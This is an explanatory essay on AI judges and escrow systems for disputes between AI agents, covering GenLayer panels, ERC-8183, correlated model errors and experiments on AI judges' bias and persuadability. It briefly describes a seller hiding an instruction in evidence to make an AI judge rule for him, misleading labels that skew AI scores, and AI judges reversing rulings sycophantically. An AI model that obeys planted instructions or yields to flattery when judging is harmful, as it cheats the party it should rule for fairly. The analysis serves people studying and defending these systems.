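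Two features of the test probably raise the scores. Only an instruction in the prompt barred the models from reading later news, so some may have found reports of the result they were supposed to work out. Also, in the typical disputed market that Wen and colleagues describe, one proposal was challenged and a second one stood. Under the rule Devor describes, such a market never reached a vote, so some of the 259 were probably easy cases in which the challenger gave up.

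Kota tested models against a better standard, the results recorded by Kalshi, a rival market whose staff check outcomes against sources named in advance. The best single model was right on 82.42% of 1,189 questions. The questions and most of the models differed from those in the other test, so this result doesn't show how much UMA's mistakes distorted that test. Kalshi's staff can also make mistakes.

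### Keeping the arbiter's money out of the result

No betting market depends on Ana's $40, but Ben has a stake in the ruling, and under a token vote he could buy tokens and vote for himself. He wouldn't bother for one sale, but a seller with 10,000 disputed sales of $40 has $400,000 at stake and can use the same tokens in every vote. Liu and colleagues account for this in their model, where an attacker who corrupts several markets at once can lose the same tokens only once. Comparing the cost of an attack with the value of a single dispute would miss this risk.

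Their remedy is to keep the vote but add a trusted reviewer. A vote could go ahead only if the voters' tokens at risk were worth at least the possible gain from cheating divided by 65%. If a cheat could gain $650,000, voters would have to commit at least $1 million, and the cheats would need to risk $650,000 of it to win. The tokens would stay locked for a while after the payout, during which anyone could pay a deposit to call in the reviewer. The reviewer would take the tokens of anyone who had voted for a wrong answer and use them to compensate the people who lost money because of it.

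Liu and colleagues estimate that paying enough voters to check the evidence would cost at most about $480 for 99% of the markets. But they assume that the reviewer is always right and that each question has one correct answer. Taking tokens from people who read "current" differently from the reviewer would punish honest voters.

*SoK* recommends drawing voters at random, so Ben couldn't count on a seat. A random draw can still pick someone who has a bet or works for the seller, and UMA, like Kleros, has nobody to screen such people out. An AI judge has no bet, but the person who chooses the model and writes its instructions may have one.

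## Escrows with an AI judge: ERC-8183 and the Internet Court

A program that pays on proof of delivery needs no bets or judge. In *TessPay*, Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026) propose such an escrow for agents. If Ana's agent used it, her $40 would go into escrow, and TessPay would collect evidence while Ben's agent worked. One source of evidence, TLSNotary, proves cryptographically what a website sent over an encrypted connection, so Ben's agent can't invent the website's reply. Another is a report from a sealed part of a computer's processor that identifies the program that ran there. The escrow pays Ben if the evidence meets conditions fixed in advance, and refunds Ana if it doesn't or if time runs out.

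Larger payments require more proof. Payments under $10 need only a simple receipt. Those from $10 to $1,000 need the full set of proofs, and those over $1,000 need extra witnesses and may have to go through a challenge period.

Ben could prove that his agent queried his database, received 500 records and passed them on, but that wouldn't show whether the firms were still at those addresses. Goenka and colleagues analyse four attacks on their design: a fake deposit, a demand for payment without proof, stolen keys and a reused signature. None involves a seller who gives a truthful proof of work that was poor.

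*RAILS* (De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) goes further by setting a minimum grade of evidence for each order. Ana's order could require a match with the public register, and the dates Ben typed into his own file would presumably be too weak. The paper's "soundness" guarantee covers only the grade of the evidence, so a ruling can satisfy it and still be wrong. The paper also lists known weaknesses of AI judges, such as a preference for longer answers, and treats a judge's opinion as one signal among several. RAILS still relies on AI judges and human arbiters for whatever exact checks can't settle, so one of them would have to decide what "current" meant.

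### One evaluator for each job

Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, leave the whole decision to a single evaluator. Their draft standard, dated February 2026, gives developers on the Ethereum blockchain a common design for escrows in which one agent hires another. A job moves through these states:

| State | What can happen next |
|---|---|
| Open | The buyer pays the price into escrow, or cancels |
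| Funded | The seller submits the work, or the evaluator rejects the job; after the expiry time, anyone can trigger a refund |
| Submitted | The evaluator approves or rejects the work; after the expiry time, anyone can trigger a refund |
| Completed | Final: the seller has the money, less any fees |
| Rejected | Final: the buyer has the money back |
| Expired | Final: the buyer has the money back |

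Ana's agent would create the job, naming Ben's agent, an evaluator and an expiry time, and then deposit the $40. Ben's agent would submit a hash of the file and send the file itself separately. Once Ana pays, she can't withdraw the money just because she changes her mind, which protects Ben while he works.

But Crapis and colleagues warn that "a malicious evaluator can complete or reject arbitrarily", and their draft provides no appeal. An evaluator also can't split the money, so Ana can't get her $4.80. In *ERC-8183*, the forum thread about the draft, a developer suggested letting a rejected job return to the funded state so that the seller could correct a small fault. Ben could then have replaced the 60 stale records. As the draft stands, Ana would have to create and fund a new job.

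If the evaluator does nothing, the buyer wins by default and gets a refund when the job expires. Stone warned against this rule, and here a crash is enough to trigger it. The buyer also chooses the expiry time, and the standard's sample code allows anything over five minutes. The code also accepts a late approval if nobody has claimed the refund, so after the deadline the outcome depends on whether the approval or the refund claim comes first.

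### What Ben has to trust

The buyer names the evaluator when creating the job, and nobody can change the choice later. If Ben objects to the evaluator, he can only turn the job down.

The standard lets the buyer be the evaluator when a job has no third party. Ana could then reject Ben's file and keep both the file and the $40. That may be tolerable when a seller makes many sales to the same customer for a few cents each, because a cheated seller loses one payment and stops serving that customer. It works poorly for a single sale to a stranger.

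An outside evaluator has no use for the file, but it depends on buyers for work, which gives it a reason to favour them. Its pay can push it towards approving. In the sample code, the evaluator earns a percentage of the price if it approves and nothing if it rejects. At 2%, it would earn 80 cents for approving Ben's file. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on how much repeat business the evaluator expects. Paying the fee for either ruling would remove the incentive to approve.

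Ben could go unpaid even if the evaluator is honest. A buyer can attach a hook, an extra program that runs before and after each step and can block it. If a hook blocked the evaluator's approval until the job expired, Ana would get her money back. Crapis and colleagues made sure that hooks can't block refunds, but hooks can still block payments to sellers. The sample code reduces this risk by accepting only hooks that the contract's administrator has approved. But the administrator can raise the fees during a job, up to the whole price, and can replace the program that holds the money.

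Ana also has to check that the contract will reject a changed price. Under the standard, her payment fails if the price differs from the one she expected, but the sample code leaves this rule out and lets the seller set the price. Ben could then raise it just before her payment goes through, up to the amount her wallet lets the contract take.

### Bonds, reviewers and reputation

For valuable jobs, Crapis and colleagues recommend judging evaluators by reputation or making them stake money. Later in the *ERC-8183* thread, a developer offers a fuller set of remedies called AgentBond, which so far runs on a test network.

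It makes the seller deposit a bond, which goes to the buyer if the work fails. This deters sellers of junk, who would otherwise lose only the payment. But the bond does harm when the evaluator is dishonest. If Ana is her own evaluator and Ben has posted a $20 bond, she can falsely reject his work, get her $40 back and take his $20. A bond from the evaluator would make more sense, but then somebody else has to decide when the evaluator was wrong.

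AgentBond gives the judging to three reviewers, who compare the order, the agent's program and its output. Two matching votes decide the outcome. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. This takes three reviews instead of one, and someone still has to choose the reviewers.

AgentBond also computes reputation from completed jobs, lost bonds and dispute results, because fake accounts can inflate ordinary ratings. But agents can also fake trades, as Ling and colleagues found on x402. AgentBond's developer estimates that all the transaction fees for a job come to $10 to $30 on Ethereum itself and 1 to 5 cents on cheaper networks built on top of it. On one of these cheaper networks, a seller could hire itself 100 times for $1 to $5 plus any platform fees, since it gets the escrowed money back each time. A wrongful rejection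 would also damage an honest seller's reputation.

In an April 2026 test, forum members set up a job worth one test dollar, with a program called AHM as evaluator. AHM failed to read the seller's address, looked up an empty one, got an error and wrongly rejected the job as a precaution. Its developer fixed the fault and ran it again, but the contract did not accept a new ruling because "rejected" is a final state.

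The second run rejected the seller anyway, and the reason is more worrying than the fault. AHM scores the seller's wallet on things like its balance and how regularly it trades, without looking at the work, and it gave this one 58 out of 100. In another test job, AHM's developer was the seller and the work was an assessment of the same firm's wallet. That assessment also gave 58, but the verdict was "approve", on the grounds that the wallet had no transactions and therefore no bad signs.

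### A panel of AI models

The evaluator of an ERC-8183 job can be a smart contract, which can pass the question on to a panel. The Internet Court, launched on 10 July 2026, offers such a panel. According to The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026), 27 companies are behind it, led by the foundation of GenLayer, a blockchain project. The article discloses a business link to a company it covers. The court connects existing systems for identity, negotiation, contracts and payment, including ERC-8183 and x402, and sends disputes to GenLayer, Kleros or UMA. Agents can write their agreements in plain language, according to Cartagena's *Internet Court aims to become the legal infrastructure for agentic commerce* (2026).

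In a March 2026 version listed on Heurist's *internetcourt* (2026), the two sides register a statement, guidelines for judging it and a definition of what counts as evidence. If they later agree on the outcome, the contract settles at once. Otherwise they submit evidence, and an AI jury finds for one side or returns "undetermined".

Ana's case depends mostly on how the statement is worded. "All 500 records were correct on the day of sale" is false, and "all 500 records came from the newest edition" is true. If the statement only says "current", the jury has to interpret the word. No verdict awards $4.80, although the agents could in principle write a separate statement for each record. If GenLayer were the evaluator of an ERC-8183 job and gave no verdict, the job would expire and Ana would get a refund.

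GenLayer's jurors are validators, the operators of the computers that run its network. According to *Optimistic Consensus Mechanism*, an older page of GenLayer's documentation, software picks five at random by default. One of them, the leader, puts the case to an AI model and proposes a ruling. The others submit encrypted votes and reveal them afterwards, and a majority accepts or rejects the proposal. If they can't agree, a new leader may propose a ruling, or the case may end undetermined.

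How independent those votes are depends on the method the contract's developer picks. The developer can have each validator work out its own answer, which a model then compares with the leader's, or have validators check only whether the leader's answer meets stated criteria. Both readings of "current" are reasonable, so a panel using the second method might approve either one, and the ruling would depend on who happened to be leader.

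Anyone can appeal before the result is final. Under GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, the appellant posts a bond, new validators join the original ones, and the panel doubles with each round until a majority agrees or every validator has taken part. Successful appellants receive a reward, and the others may lose their bond.

### Who the validators are and what they earn

A validator must stake at least 42,000 of GenLayer's tokens. Larger stakes give a better chance of selection, but GenLayer takes a square root so that big holders don't dominate:

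weight = √(0.6 × own tokens + 0.4 × tokens lent by others)

Someone with 168,000 tokens in a single validator has a weight of about 317. If they split the same tokens across four validators, each has a weight of about 159, or 635 in total. The staking rules don't limit how many validators one person can run, so the square-root weighting may do little except encourage large holders to split their tokens. Four validators with one owner are also likely to use the same AI model.

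Validators earn users' fees and newly issued tokens for "correctly validating" transactions, according to GenLayer's *Economic Model*. The network has no answer key, so "correctly" almost certainly means voting with the majority. GenLayer's setup guide, *GenVM Configuration*, supports this reading by warning that a weak model can cost a validator rewards or stake. The page on penalties, however, lists only missed deadlines as grounds for taking stake. If validators do earn rewards for agreeing, they have the same incentive as Kleros's jurors to follow the most popular model.

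Other incentives push validators toward a few models. Each validator chooses and pays for its own, so cheap ones are attractive. GenLayer recommends six by name, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, along with some budget options. Its partners give away credits, several of them for open models such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. GenLayer also ships two programs for selecting models. The default tries the validator's enabled models in arbitrary order, while the alternative sends every text question to DeepSeek V3.2 first. Validators who install the alternative and leave its settings unchanged will mostly use the same model.

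GenLayer keeps each validator's choice of model secret, so neither Ana nor any other outsider can tell whether five validators consulted five models or one. The secrecy is sensible because Ben could hide a line in his file telling an AI judge to rule for the seller, and that trick is harder to write for an unknown model. Publishing the models' names after each ruling would let outsiders count them, but over time it would also show attackers which models to prepare for.

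### Claims about speed, size and cost

GenLayer promises rulings "in seconds" in *Building Trust Infrastructure for The AI Age*. The summary of an Unchained podcast episode with its chief executive, Albert Castellana, mentions minutes and up to 1,500 validators. GenLayer's rules cap active validators at 1,000, though it can change the cap. If a panel starts at five and doubles with each appeal, only the eighth appeal would call on all 1,000. A first vote may well take seconds, but the result becomes final only when the time for appeals has run out, and an escrow that paid earlier could pay the wrong side.

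GenLayer compares itself with courts that take 344 days and cost at least $100,000. A $40 dispute would go to a small-claims court, where filing costs a tiny fraction of $100,000. Stone's AI panel, at $4, is a fairer comparison, but GenLayer gives no price in its explanation of appeals. The original user, the appellant or anyone else can pay the network's fees, and an underfunded appeal may fail.

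There is little evidence of real use. GenLayer opened a test network in June 2025, and TokenPost later reported that the main network would follow by the end of the year. In March 2026 the Internet Court was still running on a test network, where the money has no value. Unchained's summary also describes GenLayer's launch as still to come. Neither the company nor the reports of the July launch mention a ruling on real money. When such rulings come, the escrow will enforce them. Castellana argues that enforcement by escrow matters more for agents than for people, because nobody can jail an agent, but the money at stake belongs to the agent's principal.

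### What a thousand votes are worth

GenLayer bases its panels on Condorcet's theorem, which holds only if the jurors err independently. The correlation between their errors, *r*, is 0 if one model's mistake is no guide to another's and 1 if they always fail together. Suppose two models are each wrong in 20% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 4% of cases. If *r* = 0.3, both are wrong in 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 8.8% of cases, so when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 44% of the time.

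In a panel of *n* votes, correlation makes the average vote less reliable. With independent errors, its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. With correlated errors, it is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. The panel is therefore only as reliable as a smaller panel of independent voters, whose size is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Votes on the panel | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
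| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

A panel of any size is worth at most 1/*r* independent votes. At *r* = 0.3, going from five validators to 1,000 means paying for 200 times as many AI judgments to gain about one independent vote. The formula treats every pair of voters as equally correlated, but a real panel would contain clusters running the same model and a few outliers. It also assumes that later jurors are no better than the first ones, so appeals could help if validators switch to stronger models for them, as TokenPost suggests they will.

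### How often different models err together

The value of *r* for contract disputes is unknown, but researchers have measured shared mistakes on other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, random guessing among the three wrong ones would produce a match a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

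*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Both studies tested models that are now old, and they used exam questions, which differ from disputes over what a seller promised. Still, the trend is a concern for GenLayer, because a validator that buys a better model to be right more often may also become more likely to make the same mistakes as other validators.

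ThoughtProof, a developer that sells panels of AI models, posted the closest thing to a test of an evaluator's kind of checking in the ERC-8183 thread. It gave 100 statements, half clear and half borderline, to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek Chat. The three models disagreed on one clear statement and ten borderline ones. Claude was the most lenient, while GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek were almost equally strict, so ThoughtProof conceded that it had two distinct levels of strictness instead of three.

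The test had other limits, most of which ThoughtProof listed itself. The company wrote the borderline cases and gave every model the same instructions. It counted only about 200 successful calls, though three models judging 100 statements should produce 300. Most importantly, the test measured agreement between the models, so nobody can tell how many of the 40 unanimous verdicts on borderline cases were shared mistakes.

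A mixed panel should catch one model's random slips, and a hidden instruction that fools DeepSeek may not fool Claude. The panel helps much less if most models misread a trade term like "current" in the same way, because Ben would then lose in front of five validators and again in front of 1,000.

Adding people to the panel might help more. In October 2026 Jeremy Allaire, the head of Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, described a project in which AI jurors or arbitrators would judge agents' disputed work together with human arbitrators. EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* notes that Allaire did not describe the project as live. A person who has bought company data before is less likely to make the models' mistake, but would cost too much for a dispute over a $40 file.

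## How AI models rule when tested as judges

A single AI model may well decide a dispute as small as Ana and Ben's. Researchers have tested models on customer complaints, marketplace disputes and court appeals. Many of the models lean towards one side, and which side depends on the model, its version and its instructions.

### 99 complaints against Lemon

In July 2026 Federico Ast, the head of Kleros, and two colleagues reported a test of AI models on 99 disputes between the cryptocurrency exchange Lemon and its customers, in Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*. The customers had complained of unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and wrong charges. Kleros's jurors had already decided the cases, and the models got the same decision rules as the jurors.

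Lemon offers to send a customer's case to the jurors only after its staff have refused the claim and the customer has objected, according to Kleros's description of its service for companies. A ruling takes a few days and costs a few dozen dollars, which Lemon presumably pays as Kleros's client. Lemon promises to obey the ruling, but a customer who loses can still go to small-claims court. Lemon has probably already paid the most clearly valid claims, so a low success rate among the rest doesn't prove that a judge is biased.

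ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in 3 of the 99 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14. Ast and colleagues don't say how many cases appear in both counts, but a difference this lopsided would arise by chance only 1 to 13 times in 1,000, depending on the overlap. They also don't say how often the human jurors ruled for the customer, only that Claude came closer to the jurors' figure, which means the jurors ruled for at least nine customers.

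The next version of Claude, Opus 4.8, ruled on the same cases and agreed with Opus 4.7 in 88 of 99. In the other 11, it reversed ten customer wins and one customer loss, which left customers with 5 wins instead of 14.

A sign test checks whether this could be luck. If the two versions were equally generous and differed only at random, each of the 11 changes would be as likely to help the customer as to help Lemon. The changes could then go 2¹¹ = 2,048 equally likely ways, and in 12 of those at least ten changes favour Lemon. Another 12 are as lopsided in the customers' favour, so the probability of a split this uneven is 24/2,048, or about 0.012. The newer version therefore very probably does lean further towards the company, at least in disputes like Lemon's, though the test doesn't show which version was right.

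Judging by their written reasoning, the models seem to disagree about the burden of proof, the rule that decides who loses when the evidence doesn't settle the matter. One customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card unused since 2022, and Lemon produced no record of the customer approving it. Opus 4.7 thought this was a strong case of fraud. Opus 4.8 agreed that Lemon's defence was weak but ruled that the customer still had to prove the claim. Because the money had gone to a legitimate payment processor, it thought a data breach elsewhere was a more likely explanation than a failure by Lemon.

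The newer version is more consistent, but its rule strongly favours Lemon, because only Lemon could have had the approval record and it can win without producing anything. Opus 4.8 also read unclear contract terms in the company's favour, whereas courts often read them against whoever wrote them. Ben, who wrote the word "current", would prefer Opus 4.8 as judge. Ana would have to prove that the 60 records were already out of date on the day of the sale, and a search she runs a week later can't always show that.

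Ast and colleagues have an interest in the findings. Kleros sells rulings by panels of jurors, Lemon is a customer, and the article ends by recommending large panels. But they link to their data, so others can check the counts.

### Models that favour buyers

Sun and colleagues tested 14 AI models on disputes over second-hand and other online sales that juries of 17 volunteers had already decided. The models matched the jury in 41% to 64% of cases. Since the juries found for sellers 62.6% of the time, a program that always ruled for the seller would have done about as well as the best model.

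The published scores also reveal which cases the models got wrong. Write *s* for the share of seller victories that a model matched and *b* for the share of buyer victories. Overall agreement is 0.626*s* + 0.374*b*, and Sun and colleagues also publish the plain average of *s* and *b*. With two equations, one can solve for both:

| Judge | Matched the jury | When the buyer had won | When the seller had won | Share of rulings for buyers |
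|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human jury | | | | 37% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 63% | 90% | 48% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61% | 86% | 46% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59% | 81% | 46% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64% | 82% | 53% | 60% |
| CyberJurors (17 AI jurors) | 73% | 58% | 82% | 33% |

The calculation assumes that sellers won as often in the test cases as in the whole collection, and the other published scores fit that assumption. Four well-known models sided with the buyer in about two-thirds of cases, while the volunteers did so in just over a third.

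Buyers had sent in far more evidence, and the models may have treated a long, detailed complaint as a proven one. The volunteers also knew the site's customs. In a dispute over whether a seller had disclosed the wear on a hat, a GPT model that couldn't see the pictures decided that the seller had not. Gemini saw the yellowing in the photographs but made up a claim that the hat was "97% new". Some of the disagreement may come from the volunteers' mistakes, since nobody checked their verdicts either, but those mistakes probably don't explain the whole gap of nearly 30 points.

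CyberJurors, which Sun and colleagues built on a cheap Gemini model, shows how much instructions can change an AI judge's rulings. The bare model matched the volunteer jury in 54% of their development cases. Adding written rules raised this to 59%, and making the model work through the evidence step by step raised it to 67%. Having seventeen AI jurors discuss each case raised it to 70%, and adding summaries of past verdicts raised it to 73%. The final system no longer leaned toward buyers, and ruled for them slightly less often than the volunteers did.

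The discussion and past verdicts add little for the computing they use. Seventeen jurors used about 17 times as much computing as one and gained five or six points. In close cases, where the volunteers had split 11 to 6, the AI jurors' first vote matched the volunteers' verdict only 37% of the time, and discussion added nine points. The models tested on UMA's disputed bets had matched its voters far more often, but many of those bets depended on facts in the news.

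### Following the rules to the letter

A small dispute would seem to need a judge who always applies the rules. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025), the earliest test of this kind, used GPT-4o, which is now long out of date. It gave the model a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The versions of the case varied in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision fitted precedent.

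Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o an experiment that had already been run on federal judges and law students. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as the students had, whereas sympathy influenced the judges. They reworded the instructions in several ways to make GPT-4o rule more like the judges, but none worked.

In a later experiment, GPT-5 had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a case. It gave the legally correct answer every time, while federal judges did so 52% of the time. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on Posner's April 2026 lecture, the judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

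Posner nevertheless doubts that AI should replace judges. Models learn from published opinions, which give the official reasons for a decision but omit much of what influenced the judge. The reasons a model gives may also not be why it ruled as it did. Law students, like the models, rule by the book, and Posner asked the audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" In a close case, Posner would prefer "a human to flip the coin", so that people can argue about it.

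An AI judge that rules like a law student seems a good choice for a dispute over a $40 file, since it never tires and costs a few cents. Posner's objections are strongest for courts, whose rulings bind others and sometimes change the law, whereas Ana's case won't set a precedent. Strictness also helps agents, because they can plan around a rule they know the judge will apply. If Ben's agent delivers two days late and the order sets a deadline, sympathy for Ben only makes the ruling harder to predict.

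Problems arise when the rule contains a word open to interpretation, like "current". Posner mentioned a federal appeals judge who had asked an AI model whether putting in a trampoline at ground level counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Ana and Ben have the same kind of question. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) argues that the models aren't yet fit to answer such questions in a judge's chambers.

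When a rule is unclear, a strict judge has to fall back on some default, such as which side must prove what. Lemon's cases show that two versions of one model can have different defaults under identical instructions. A simple fix is to write the defaults down. A rule that each side must produce the records only it can keep would probably have settled the $60 card charge, whichever version of Claude was judging. A rule that unclear advertising counts against the seller would give Ana a good chance of winning. But the more closely a judge follows the rules, the more influence their author has over the outcome, and neither Lemon's customers nor Ana wrote the rules that apply to them.

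The choice of remedy needs the same attention. *DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for human judges of car-insurance and domain-name disputes. It can accept or reject each side's demands one at a time, so neither side has to win everything. If Ana asked for a full refund and, failing that, for $4.80, a judge working this way could refuse the full refund and grant the $4.80.

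### When one side has the better agent

Agents may argue cases as well as make deals for the people they represent, and some will argue better than others. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how much this difference matters. They used 15 appeals, five each from the US, from England and Wales, and from Ireland. The real judges had split on all of them, which shows that competent people can disagree about the answers.

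Four AI models, acting as advocates, wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of each case. Suttle and Lillis then gave 20 AI judges pairs of opposing arguments by different advocates. Some of the judges were the same model with different amounts of reasoning. They ran 24,000 trials. Each advocate's side was random, so a judge that ruled only on the merits would have let each advocate win about half the time.

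The stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. That is an average over all pairings. When the strongest met the weakest, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the range was 63% to just over 90%. Suttle and Lillis also reran the contests between those two with the sides in reverse order:

| Judge | Strongest advocate beat the weakest | Ruling changed when the order was reversed |
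|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 for the order test) | 67% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, without reasoning | 90% | 16% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% |

GPT-5 nano would be a very poor judge, even though it looks the hardest to sway. It changed its ruling in more than half the cases when the two sides swapped places, so it probably couldn't tell a strong argument from a weak one.

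The smaller figures in the last column are less alarming than Suttle and Lillis suggest. With no arguments to read, Gemini gave its usual answer 92% of the time. Two runs would therefore disagree by chance in up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or 15%, of cases, so the 11% of its rulings that changed may have nothing to do with order. Claude Sonnet gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so chance would explain changed rulings in at most 6% of cases, about a third of the 18% observed, and order seems to have affected its rulings.

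A judge should respond to better arguments, since otherwise there would be no point in hearing the parties. But an argument might win because it is better written, not because its legal content is stronger. Suttle and Lillis gave one copy of an AI advocate the arguments that the real lawyers had used and had it argue against another copy that had only the facts. The copy with the lawyers' arguments won all eight match-ups, though with between 51% and 68% of the rulings, so the legal content had some effect.

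Style, or something else that lawyers don't value, probably affects AI judges' rulings too. Two law graduates compared pairs of the same arguments. Like the AI judges, both rated GPT-5.1 highest, but the AI judges consistently put GPT-4o last and neither graduate did. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their ratings are an unreliable standard. Suttle and Lillis didn't test human judges, whom a good advocate may sway just as easily.

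Suppose Ana's agent runs on the weakest of the four models and Ben's on the strongest, in a case that could go either way. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, her chance of winning would fall from 50% to about 27%, an average loss of about $9 on a $40 claim. A better model could write her 300 words for a few cents, so almost any principal can afford a good advocate, as long as the agent's provider doesn't use a poor one to save money.

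Ana can't easily buy practice with the judge. If Ben has 1,000 disputes a year and 300 of them are close, winning 58% to 71% of those instead of half gives him 24 to 63 extra wins, worth $960 to $2,520. That would pay for testing hundreds of drafts of his standard reply on the same judge before he files one. The advocates in the experiment had no such feedback, so Suttle and Lillis may have understated what a repeat player can do.

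An arbiter could reduce the gap by taking only the evidence from each side and having one model write both arguments. It could also judge every case twice, reversing the order of the arguments the second time, and treat a changed ruling as a sign that the case is close. An escrow that allows splitting could then divide the money, or a person could review the file.

In another of the experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 first decided each case without arguments and then read an argument for the side it had ruled against. It changed its ruling in 11% of cases when it read the argument afresh, but in 55% when the argument came as a reply to its earlier ruling. Suttle and Lillis connect this with sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with whoever is talking to it. A losing party who can reply to the judge therefore has a big advantage, so an appeal should start again from the case file with both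 sides present.

### Length, labels and jargon

Advocates who write more get mixed results from AI judges. In Suttle and Lillis's data, the advocate who made more separate points won 59% of the time before Qwen3-8B, a small model, but only 43% before Gemini 3 Pro with a short reasoning allowance. Padding an argument may therefore help before the cheap models likely to judge small disputes and backfire before better ones.

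Labels can change a score too. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked seven AI judges to grade answers to test questions, then changed only the presentation by adding a scholarly-looking citation, a few filler phrases, or a note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful. Unflattering labels lowered scores more than flattering ones raised them. Ben could similarly add a line about his satisfied customers, which is irrelevant to Ana's 60 records. Grading test answers isn't the same as weighing a dispute, and most of those judges are old models, so the size of the effect on a current model judging a dispute is uncertain.

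Xu and colleagues also examined the internal activity of three of the judges. Misleading labels shifted this activity in a consistent direction, and measuring the shift helped predict which scores the labels would distort. Given one distorted score and one sound one, from kinds of question not used to develop it, the measurement identified the distorted one 82% of the time, compared with about 63% for a method that used only the text. An arbiter could use this measurement to flag doubtful rulings, but only if it can read the model's internal activity, which it can't do with a closed model rented from an AI company.

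People are vulnerable to the same tactics. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates between two AI models about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, a logical fallacy or an early claim meant to frame the rest. Together, these tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right.

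None of the four tactics had a significant effect by itself. The experiment used only debates in which the tactic had already swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical long-winded complaint probably has less effect. Human jurors on Taobao or Kleros would be vulnerable to some of these tactics, and replacing them with AI doesn't remove the problem. A party can also write evidence specifically to manipulate an AI judge.

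### Choosing the model is choosing the judge

Companies that often go to arbitration have long cared who the arbitrator is. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied about 9,000 disputes between American investors and their brokers. Both sides chose from the same randomly drawn list of arbitrators, yet those with a record of favouring the industry were about 40% more likely to be selected than those who favoured consumers. The firms knew the names from earlier cases, while most customers were seeing the list for the first time.

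AI makes it much easier to learn how a judge tends to rule. A broker needs years of cases to learn an arbitrator's habits, whereas Lemon could run all its old disputes through every model on the market in an afternoon and write the most favourable one into its terms. By the counts above, replacing Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT 5.5 would turn 11 of 99 rulings in Lemon's favour, without anyone bribing or even instructing the judge. A consumer group can't run the same comparison because it doesn't have Lemon's files.

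Models can differ much more than they did in Lemon's disputes. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment in which five AI systems made 158,388 decisions. Each system had to advise someone who could make more money by breaking a contract and fully compensating the other side. GPT-5 advised breaking it every time, one of the Gemini models in 71.3% of cases and Claude Opus 4.1 in 3.9%. All five correctly worked out when breaking the contract would be more profitable, so they disagreed about whether a promise should be kept even then.

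The models, which date from 2025, were advising a client rather than ruling on a dispute, and Rizner works for Filevine, which sells legal technology. But a judge who thinks Ben may break a contract as long as he pays damages may well treat his breach differently from one who thinks he broke his word. Telling the models to act as the client's lawyer moved Opus 4.1 up 24 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro down 21, so giving different models the same instruction won't make them alike.

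### Disclosure, approved lists and the right to object

Ast and colleagues propose adapting the safeguards of human arbitration. Parties would learn which model and version decided their case, institutions would keep lists of approved models, and a party could challenge a model with a known lean. Rizner also argues for disclosing models and prompts, and suggests that parties name a "model of record" in advance.

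Disclosing an arbiter's model and prompt is easy, and nothing else works without it. The prompt matters as much as the model's name, because written rules changed the judges' rulings so much in Sun and colleagues' tests. Knowing that "Claude Opus 4.8" will decide her case doesn't help Ana unless she also knows how often it has ruled for buyers and for sellers. The arbiter would have to publish those rates, preferably with the rates for other models on the same cases. But disclosure also helps anyone who wants to practise on the judge, which is why GenLayer hides its validators' models.

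If the contract names the model in advance and Ben writes the terms, Ben picks the judge. The model may also become unavailable before the contract ends. Suttle and Lillis had to switch from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 partway through their research for this reason. Naming only "Claude" instead of an exact version lets the judge change with every update. The clause should at least state who picks the replacement.

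Whoever maintains an approved list of models could test each new version on a fixed set of old disputes before admitting it. The set probably doesn't need to be large, since Lemon's 99 cases, with 11 disagreements, were enough to expose the change in Claude. If the organisation maintaining the list earns its fees from companies, it will feel some pressure to keep the models that companies like.

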